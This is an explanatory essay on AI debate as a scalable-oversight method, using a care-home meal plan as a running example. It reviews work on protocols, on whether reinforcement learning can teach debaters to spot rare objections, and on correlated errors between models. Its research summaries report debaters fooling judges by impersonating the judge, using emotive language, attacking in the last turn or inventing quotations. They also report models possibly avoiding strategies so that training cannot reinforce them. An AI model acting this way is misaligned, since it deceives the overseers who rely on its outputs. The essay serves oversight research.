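Prover-estimator debate's guarantees hold only on average over many questions, but this protocol works on each question. Following its rules is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Most importantly, Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, whereas in the 2018 theorem he had to know which of Alice's sub-claims was wrong. He doesn't even have to suspect that anything is wrong, so the protocol could in principle catch an error that both debaters sincerely make.

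Bob now does little more than follow a calculation and pick at random, so he may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without him in some cases. They argue that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In their protocol, a single AI system answers a checker's questions, and the checker compares a few of the answers with human judgment. This works for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change, and they suggest making computations robust in this way by rephrasing questions or asking several people. The protocol can't work when the result depends on every human answer, because the checker would have to verify them all.

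### A value error that sampling can catch

Suppose the care home has 60 residents, and Alice claims that most of them would be content with plan F. She breaks this into 60 sub-claims, one for each resident, and says that 40 would be content. In reality, only six residents would be, all of them among those 40. Bob is a copy of Alice and agrees with her about every resident.

He follows the rules anyway and picks one of the 40 at random, with an 85% chance of picking someone who would hate the plan. The manager then has to say whether, for example, the woman in room 12 would be content to eat there every day. A manager who has been thinking only about falls may see the problem once asked, or can go and ask her. Alice loses, although neither debater had noticed anything wrong with the plan.

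In the earlier games, Bob had no reason to raise an objection he hadn't thought of. Here the rules require a question about a particular resident, and the answer exposes the error.

The judge now has to recognise the flaw. If the manager assumes that the woman in room 12 would be fine, Alice wins that run, and she will keep winning if the manager assumes the same about everyone. Repeating the debate helps when Bob has made an unlucky choice, but not when the judge is consistently wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses protocols that might tolerate some wrong human answers.

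### When the argument leaves something out

Alice was caught because her sub-claims happened to be about what the residents would think. If she hasn't thought about their daily lives, she is more likely to argue that plan F is acceptable because four things are true:

- It reduces falls.
- The staff can carry it out.
- It fits the budget.
- It complies with the safety rules.

Suppose all four sub-claims are true. Bob picks one at random, the debate continues, and the manager correctly finds that Alice is right about it. Bob could repeat this a thousand times without catching her, because her mistake is to think that these four sub-claims settle the question.

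This doesn't contradict the theorem. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree at the start on an aggregator, a rule for combining the sub-claims. By definition, if the aggregator accepts a breakdown, correct answers to its sub-claims give the correct answer to the original question. So if Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her answers must be false. Bob's chance of at least 1/ρ depends on there being a false answer to find. In the care home, four correct answers lead to a false conclusion, so his chance is zero.

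The aggregator can reject a bad breakdown, and Alice loses if it does. Li and colleagues require that people can easily check whether a breakdown is valid. For plan F, somebody has to notice that an acceptable plan needs more than these four things. The manager is also thinking about falls, and so may well approve the list. The judge therefore has to be right about what belongs in the argument as well as about the final claim.

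The older protocols have the same gap. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's written argument might include the step "these four facts make the plan acceptable." Bob could dispute that step, but he would do so only if he predicted that a person would disagree with it.

Prover-estimator debate can even penalise Bob for being right. Suppose he has learned to be wary of care plans and gives plan F only a 60% chance of being acceptable. Alice says this is too low and presents her four sub-claims. If Bob accepts them, they imply that the plan is certainly acceptable, and Alice earns a reward for the difference between that certainty and his 60%. If he denies one, she can pursue it until the manager confirms it is true. Bob loses by expressing a justified doubt because the rules treat the four sub-claims as the whole question.

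Adding more evidence may not help either. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable, but they don't know how often people could find such evidence or tell whether it was independent. Suppose Alice cites 30 studies in which residents under similar plans said they were satisfied, and all 30 used the same questionnaire about pain, safety and food. Each study is genuine, and the argument would survive the loss of several, but none covered companionship. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may fail on such questions because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

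### Asking whether anything is missing

The rules could turn an omission into a false sub-claim by making Alice add a fifth claim, that nothing else about the plan would change the verdict. Barnes and Christiano made a similar change after finding that dishonest debaters could mislead judges with claims that were all true. The honest debater had to attack one of the claims, but none was false. They therefore added to each round the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round, and the honest debater could choose this question and explain what was misleading. A change like this would work well for a debater that had thought of the residents' company and needed somewhere to mention it, but Alice and Bob haven't thought of it.

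If Bob checks claims at random, he can question the fifth claim without having thought of it himself. When all five claims must be true, he picks the fifth claim one time in five. Including it raises the sensitivity only from 4 to 5. The hard part is deciding whether the fifth claim is true.

The question of whether the plan overlooks anything is worth including, because being asked outright might remind the manager of the residents' lunches. But a manager who has just accepted the four claims as sufficient may answer that nothing is missing.

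Otherwise, Alice has to break the fifth claim down. She might list every consideration that could matter and say that each one is either covered or unimportant. All of these statements must be true, so a list of 10,000 considerations has a sensitivity of 10,000. Alice would lose because her argument is too sensitive, even if the plan were good. Relaxing the limit would mean asking people on the order of 10,000 questions about a single plan. The lower bound shows that no black-box protocol can do much better on this list. Alice also writes the list herself, so it includes only considerations she can think of.

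A short list could work if somebody other than the debaters wrote it. Suppose a regulator requires every care plan to meet ten standards, including that residents keep their company and can go outside. Alice would then have to claim that plan F meets all ten. If she wrongly believes that residents who eat in their bedrooms still have enough company, one of her sub-claims is false. If that is the only standard the plan fails, Bob has a one in ten chance of picking it at random in each run, and he would find it within 44 runs about 99% of the time, provided the manager judges it correctly. Neither debater needs to notice the problem, because the people who wrote the standards had already thought of company.

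Such lists are most useful for values that people already know to check. They would help less with an error like the four models' shared misjudgment of mumbling at the cinema, which few people would think to list.

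## Can training teach the debaters to see the flaw?

Training might make such lists less necessary by changing what the debaters notice. A defender of debate could point out that a winning objection is always rewarded. Mentioning the residents' company would raise Bob's chance of beating plan F from 30% to 90%. Over many thousands of debates, the debaters should find an objection that effective through self-play, just as Go programs found strong moves that nobody had taught them.

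The reply is right about the prize. But training can award the prize only after a debater has raised the objection.

### An argument has to be tried before it can win

Developers usually train debaters by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model makes an argument, the judge gives a verdict, and training adjusts the weights so that winning arguments become more likely and losing ones less likely. This process doesn't give the model a better argument it could have made.

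In the simplest version, the average push towards an argument is proportional to

p × (r − r̄),

where p is the chance that the debater makes the argument, r is how often the argument wins, and r̄ is the debater's average win rate. Suppose Bob complains about staffing in 30% of debates and wins 40% of them, while his other arguments win 30%. His average is 33%, so the push towards staffing is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021. Suppose he mentions the residents' company once in a million debates. This objection would win 90% of the time, but the push towards it is about 37,000 times weaker.

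Even that weak push is only an average, because training doesn't push Bob towards the objection at all until he first raises it. The chance that he raises it at least once in n debates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often Bob raises the objection | Chance that it appears in 100,000 debates | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 debates | Over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
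| Once in 1 million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| Once in 10 million | 1% | 30 million |

The objection must then persuade the judge. If it does so 90% of the time, the chance of at least one win falls from 9.5% to 8.6%. These figures also assume that every debate is about a plan like F. If only one debate in 100 is about such a plan, the chance falls from 9.5% to 0.1%.

A single win may not change much. Suppose the objection always wins, and each win doubles Bob's chance of using it again. He would need a million debates on average for the first win, half a million more for the second, and about two million in total before the objection became common. Each time training makes staffing complaints more likely, it also makes his other arguments slightly less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

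Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used 512 debates per training step and estimated that 100 steps would cost about $250. An objection with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each debate would have a 5% chance of appearing at least once in those 51,200 debates. At the same price per debate, raising that to 95% would cost about $15,000, which any large AI company could afford, though bigger models would cost more. For an objection a thousand times rarer, the same 95% chance would cost about $15 million, and nobody would know beforehand that the objection existed.

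Searching for a move in Go is easier than searching for an argument, because a board has only 361 points and a program can list every possible move. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used a search rule that favoured pixels the debater had seldom tried. Arguments are too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. A language model therefore mostly tries word sequences to which it already assigns a high probability.

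However, training doesn't have to reach the objection in one step. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can lead to behaviours the original model had almost no chance of producing, because each update changes what the model tries next. Bob might first complain that meals on trays go cold, then that staff have no time to chat, and finally that residents eat alone. This works if each complaint wins a little more often than his usual arguments. If the complaint about cold food loses, training will steer him away from the subject.

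Bob could also learn a general habit. Suppose debates about hospital rotas and school timetables reward him for imagining each affected person's day. If he did the same with plan F, his chance of mentioning lunch might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and he would almost certainly discover the objection. This is probably the best reason to expect training to reveal flaws that neither debater sees at first.

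Debates can also teach the models how managers react when someone mentions lunch, which the models can't learn from ratings of unopposed plans. If the judge is a model, though, the debaters can learn only what that model has learned about people.

### Paying rivals to search

Milgrom and Roberts studied parties that already had the relevant information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to motivate people to gather it, and found an advantage in paying opponents to argue for different causes.

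This is a rough version of their reasoning, with invented numbers. A manager has to choose between two plans and settles for a compromise if there is evidence for both or for neither. Searching for evidence for one plan takes effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The manager can't see how hard anyone searches, so pay can depend only on the decision.

Suppose the manager hires one investigator and pays a bonus whenever the evidence favours one plan over the other. If the investigator searches for evidence for only one plan, the chance of a bonus is 60%. Searching for both lowers it to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search therefore reduces expected pay, however large the bonus. A bonus for compromise would be worse, because the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

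Now suppose the manager hires an advocate for each plan and pays a bonus to whichever one wins. An advocate can win only by searching, and if its opponent searches too, it wins 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. Both advocates will therefore search if the bonus is more than about 4.2 times the cost of a search.

Debate has the same advantage, because Bob gains by finding evidence against Alice's plan even if she finds evidence for it. But if each advocate's search succeeded only once in a million attempts, the bonus would have to be over a million times the cost of a search to make searching worthwhile. A debater gets the same reward for every win, however hard the winning objection was to find.

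Irving and colleagues expected a losing debater to take risks, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. It might look for a subtle argument with a small chance of winning, but it might also lie. To discourage lying, they suggested that the judge could award scores between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss, so that a debater would have no reason to take a gamble that lowered its average score. This would also discourage Bob from trying unusual objections that mostly fail. If both debaters offer F and expect to win half the time, neither is behind, so neither has this reason to gamble.

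### Getting debaters to try different things

A debater's criticisms of the same plan vary from run to run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this variation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They kept a debate fixed up to a certain turn, then sampled several independent replies. If one of Bob's replies mentioned lunch and won while the others lost, training would make that reply more likely.

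Bob gets repeated attempts at the same flaw if his opponent is kept fixed. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice's model and trained only Bob, using the correct answers to mathematics problems. When they rewarded Bob for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well, which they took as a sign that the model already had the latent ability. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or the judge was hard to persuade.

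A critic can therefore get better at recognising errors when somebody supplies the right answers. For the care home plan, those answers would have to come from people who knew what it was like to live under it.

It isn't clear how much training the critic adds to having one. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests a substitute for training that needs less compute, using programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic was no better than none.

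Arcadia Alignment considers its result inconclusive, and the method couldn't have revealed a new kind of objection anyway, because selection only chooses among critiques the model already produces. With 50 critiques per solution, an objection that the model raises once in a million critiques would appear for about one solution in 20,000.

Another approach is to reward variety directly. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, started with 35 short instructions for debaters, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. After each round, the researchers discarded the less successful half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. (In one family, kept bad as a control, they discarded the better half.) Because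 they selected instructions only within each family, one successful style couldn't eliminate all the others.

After 20 generations, this method had produced more varied and more persuasive instructions than simply asking a model for the same number of new ones. The average distance between instructions, using numerical representations of their meaning, was 0.366 instead of 0.296. In one run, rationality led for most of the contest, but deception overtook it in the last two generations.

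Reedi and colleagues changed only the instructions, not the models' weights. Their seven families are also styles of persuasion, and a debater could use all seven to talk about staffing. A version for care plans might instead have one family for each group affected, such as residents, relatives and night staff. Debaters would then be much more likely to raise the lunch objection, but the person who chose the groups would have done part of the work of finding it.

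### Copies and forgetting

In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model, so they search for objections in the same places. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of raising an objection in a debate, the chance that it comes up at least once in 100,000 debates is 9.5% with one copy and 18% with two. An unrelated opponent with a one-in-10,000 chance per debate would almost certainly raise it. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, researchers suggested that a critic from another model family might raise qualitatively different objections, and planned to test the idea. One advantage of self-play is that when one copy learns an objection, the other learns it too.

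When Wells and colleagues let two debaters each propose a solution, the two copies often gave essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. This was one reason the researchers switched to a proposer-critic format.

Debaters may also forget how to point out flaws. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then lose the second skill because there are no lies left to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Something similar could happen with a value error. If debaters stopped offering plans like F, they would no longer practise objecting to them and might miss the same flaw in a later plan.

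Irving and colleagues suggested training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages, which sometimes prevents such cycles. Kenton and colleagues checked for cycles by having debaters play against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents, and found no clear ones. But their critic got constant practice, since it earned its reward only by attacking.

### Showing that nothing was left untried

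The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on training reaching something close to a global equilibrium, in which no other policy would do noticeably better. Developers can more easily show a local equilibrium, by checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. But two debaters that both offer plan F and each win half the time could pass this check, even if either could win far more debates with one sentence about lunch.

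Buhl and colleagues therefore require what they call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They don't yet know how to obtain it and call this a major gap in their argument.

They worry most that a model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A shared blind spot is closer to another failure they mention, in which training gets stuck before reaching the best solution. They guess that such failures matter less, but they have no good evidence against this one.

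Some of their early ideas would be less useful for finding blind spots. One is to draw many samples from a trusted model and measure how much the best ones improve on ordinary play. This would reveal the lunch objection only if the trusted model happened to produce it. Another is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward falls. If her reward doesn't fall, her plan might be sound, or Bob might still not have thought of the flaw.

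A third idea is to look for patterns in a model's weights that suggest that some additional training data would greatly affect its reward. This looks more promising for blind spots because no debater has to raise the objection first, but it is still only a proposal.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is wrong. A thorough search finds whatever wins, including ways to mislead the judge.

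### What debate training has taught models so far

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on a reading test. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, the judge couldn't see them, and debaters could support their case with verified quotations. Anthropic (2023) had already tried training on the same kind of test.

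Arnesen and colleagues found that model judges answered more accurately after hearing debaters trained to win. Judges did not become more accurate when the researchers instead trained a consultant, a single model that argues without an opponent, to persuade them. But the debaters had a story containing all the evidence they needed, and the researchers told each one which answer to defend. The experiment showed that training can improve how debaters present evidence, but it didn't test whether they could learn to notice something they had been unable to see.

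Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the proposer choose its own answer. In their main experiment, Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution within a word limit, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

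| What determined Alice's reward | Her peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included passages where she pretended to be the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because on questions without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

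Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He came to rely on pointing out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify, and on quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. He did this even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. In early tests without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations.

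Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. With a weak judge, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. These findings come from a single run of each method.

The critic in this experiment learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotional language, and the weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the proposal and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Proposals still became more accurate, apparently because the judge was still more likely to accept a better one. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the debaters, which could solve most of them before training.

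Kenton and colleagues found that learning to fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. This puts rare objections at a disadvantage in training. An emphatic tone could help Bob in every debate, so training can reinforce it often, whereas the sentence about lunch helps only against plans that isolate people.

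None of these studies shows debaters learning to make a new kind of objection. Kenton and colleagues come closest, because their critic learned to rely on real gaps in Alice's reasoning. But they had told it to look for errors, and they don't report how often it pointed out such gaps before training. Training may only have made it less likely to concede. The clearest new behaviours, such as agreeing first and attacking last, are ways to win without finding anything new about the answer.

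The studies also used tasks with known answers, so researchers could tell a real flaw from an invented one. Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for questions involving value judgements, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

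## How often do two AI models miss the same error?

The chance that both debaters miss a flaw depends on c, the correlation between their misses, but the earlier calculations did not determine c. Several research groups have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, mostly by giving them questions with known answers.

### Measuring shared error

Two accurate models often give the same answer simply because both are usually right, so their rate of agreement doesn't show how often they miss the same error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. For two models that are each right half the time, that minimum is 25%.

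An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. If o is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy, then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, this would happen on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The models are both wrong on 7% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. When two models are equally accurate, κ equals c.

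Goel and colleagues fault error consistency for counting two different wrong answers as agreement and for ignoring how confident the models are. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. It calculates how often the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It then adjusts for chance agreement, as before, assuming that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly. For example, if two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

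Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. Their data came from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average rate of matching wrong answers | 60% | 42% |
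| Rate if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Random guessing underestimates how often unrelated models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question about the capital of Australia offers Sydney, Perth and Hobart as wrong options, most wrong answers will be Sydney, even from models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates chance agreement separately for each question, from the wrong answers of other models. This correction matters for explaining why models err together, but it matters less for debate, because if every model falls for a wrong answer, both debaters do too.

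### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predicted matching errors. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, a shared company raised the rate by only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The rate was 13 to 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

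Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models in both studies are now old, but if the trend has continued, debaters built from today's best models share more of their errors than those older models did.

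Two later studies measured correlations directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers provide less information than two independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models share blind spots, because all sensible forecasters are wrong when something unlikely happens.

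### Checking an answer instead of giving one

These studies asked models to answer questions, whereas a critic in a debate looks for faults in another model's answer. A model that can't solve a problem might still recognise a bad solution, so its errors as a checker could be less correlated with those of the model it checks.

Some evidence counts against this hope. Goel and colleagues had nine models use their own knowledge to grade other models' written answers. Each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested checking more directly, with six small models that answer questions about medical images. When asked whether their own wrong answers were correct, the models said yes 71% of the time.

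A checker might do this because it is lenient with every model. Jin and colleagues therefore gave every model's wrong answers to all six models, in fresh sessions and without saying which model had produced them. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 90% at 8.53. The ratios account for differences in how lenient the checkers are and how plausible each model's errors are.

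Even when a model worked through the question again without seeing the wrong answer, its new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. These models weren't rewarded for finding faults, as they would be in a debate, and a rewarded critic might look harder. But a critic that makes the same mistake whenever it works on the question would still find nothing to object to.

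Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song measured the overlap between two review sessions as the percentage of their combined findings that both reported. Two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37% to 46%.

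One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. However, a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did.

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 54, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.3. Omissions were especially hard to find. In the four set-ups that Song breaks down by type of error, reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions. Leaving the residents' company out of a plan is an omission of this kind.

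Song's results are tentative. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model sessions against the original output.

### Why repeated checks stop helping

If one check misses a flaw, a developer could run another. Suppose 100 sound plans and 100 flawed ones go through a series of checks by copies of one model, and the developer adopts a plan only if it passes every check. No check rejects a sound plan. Every check misses the flaw in the same 20 flawed plans, and each check has a 50% chance of catching the flaw in each of the other 80.

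The first check catches 40 flawed plans and lets 60 through. The last column of the table shows the predictions based on this result alone, assuming every check lets through 60% of the flawed plans that remain.

| Number of checks | Flawed plans still accepted | Accepted plans that are sound | Prediction if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 40 | 71% | 74% |
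| 3 | 30 | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | about 23 | 82% | 93% |
| 10 | about 20 | 83% | 99% |

The second check does worse than the first because the first has already caught the easier flaws. After five checks, this model will never reject nearly nine in ten of the remaining flawed plans. The share of sound plans can't rise above 100 / 120, or 83%, no matter how many checks follow.

This is a simple version of a model by Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In general, if a share p of answers is sound before any checks and the checker never notices a share s of the flawed ones, the share of accepted answers that are sound can't exceed

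p / (p + (1 − p)s).

Han shows that correlation between checks lets more errors through even when there are no permanent blind spots. Suppose half the answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times as many as if the checks were independent. If checkers sometimes reject sound answers too, adding more checks can even make the accepted answers worse. Han derives these results mathematically and tests them on simulated data. To make checks less alike, Han proposes changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence.

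Measurements of real models fit this pattern. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from one model helped, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes averaged out only the model's random errors, so its consistent errors remained.

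### Evidence that models can catch what others miss

Peng and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence against a large shared blind spot. They compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which all did well at the task. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding.

When checking coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two models were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict critic could catch some of the errors a permissive proposer misses, but it would also raise more false alarms.

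An overlap of 16% is higher than chance, but lower than if the models shared most of their errors. Suppose two checkers are each wrong about 8% of cases, roughly the error rate on the research reports. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 4% of the cases that at least one of them got wrong. An overlap of 16%, measured this way, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which is low enough that a second model would be a real help.

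A model can also catch its own mistakes under the right conditions. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task ten times, then used the same model to check the results. The tasks involved spreadsheets, code and professional documents. One copy investigated claims the attempts disagreed on, and another tried to refute claims they all agreed on. Both could consult the source files, run calculations and use written guides to common errors. The model then revised its work, which scored higher than a single attempt by an average of 6.2 points across five benchmarks for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

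In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, three attempts at a financial report disagree about a company's revenue but all give it in dollars. The first checker determines the amount by finding out which version of the source report is final. The second looks up the currency and finds that it should be euros. The model had the same files when it wrote the reports, but it now has a narrower task and looks at evidence it had overlooked.

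Jin and colleagues got a similar benefit from narrow questions. They had the model identify one visible feature that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the errors it had accepted, but also withdrew 12% of the correct answers it had accepted. Han also cites Tsui's study of 14 open models, which failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In a debate, Bob sees Alice's answer as someone else's, so self-play may work better than studies of self-correction suggest.

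However, most of the gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from disagreement. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing the best of Claude's ten attempts with the checkers' help raised scores over the average attempt by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 when they all agreed. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived, the checker had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues gave the checker the guides because they say it needs to know beforehand how such work goes wrong. In the care home, two copies that both omit the residents' company produce no disagreement to investigate, and a guide helps only if its writer thought of company.

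### What would debaters from different developers gain?

If copies of the same model share blind spots, Alice and Bob could instead be models from different companies. The evidence suggests this would help, but less than you might expect.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated when they judged which of two answers was better. On a general test, the average correlation among leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among different Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The leading models were more accurate than the open-weight ones but shared more of their errors. In the study of Fermi questions, errors were also not distinguishably more correlated among models from the same family than among other models.

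*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. Choosing models from different developers didn't reduce the overlap in their errors. Error consistency was 0.78 between a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, and a similarly sized Gemma model, from Google, but 0.52 between the same Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model. The large Qwen and Gemma models both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

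Many of these shared errors occurred because both models were cautious. In one case, the claim named two men sentenced for throwing bacon at a mosque, while the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming them. Both larger models answered that there wasn't enough information. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as human fact-checkers had. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so a different prompt might have prevented some of these errors.

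Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure closer to debate, in which some models proposed findings for or against a claim and another model audited them. Replacing a Qwen auditor with Gemma didn't make the auditor's errors more independent of Qwen's. The largest gain came from having the smaller, more decisive Qwen model audit the larger, more cautious one. Using the audited verdicts where available raised the larger model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but only to the level the smaller model reached alone. A developer choosing Bob should therefore measure which errors he catches that Alice misses, rather than assume he will catch them because he comes from another company.

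A very different opponent may also be a weak one. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used one fixed model to check mathematics by models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from one of the larger models, apparently because better models make subtler mistakes. On harder problems, a weaker checker accepted 42% of wrong answers, while stronger checkers accepted only 5% to 9%. Debate needs opponents of similar strength. Open-weight models now trail the leading ones by only months, so a developer might find an opponent that is both different and strong enough, but models of similar strength tend to make similar errors.

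Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces new mistaken objections. In Song's study, about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. These were most often claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

A rough calculation suggests that pairing debaters from different developers could remove about half of the joint misses caused by correlation. If each debater finds 60% of flaws, then by the joint-miss formula both miss 38% of flaws when the correlation c is 0.9, about the figure for one model's repeated answers to Fermi questions. Both miss 26% when c is 0.42, the figure for judges from different companies, and both would miss 16% if c were 0. These correlations come from different tasks, so they can't show what would happen in any particular debate.

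### Do the results apply to values?

Nearly all of these studies concern facts, code and mathematics, because they need an answer key and questions about values seldom have one. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preferences because they couldn't label them reliably.

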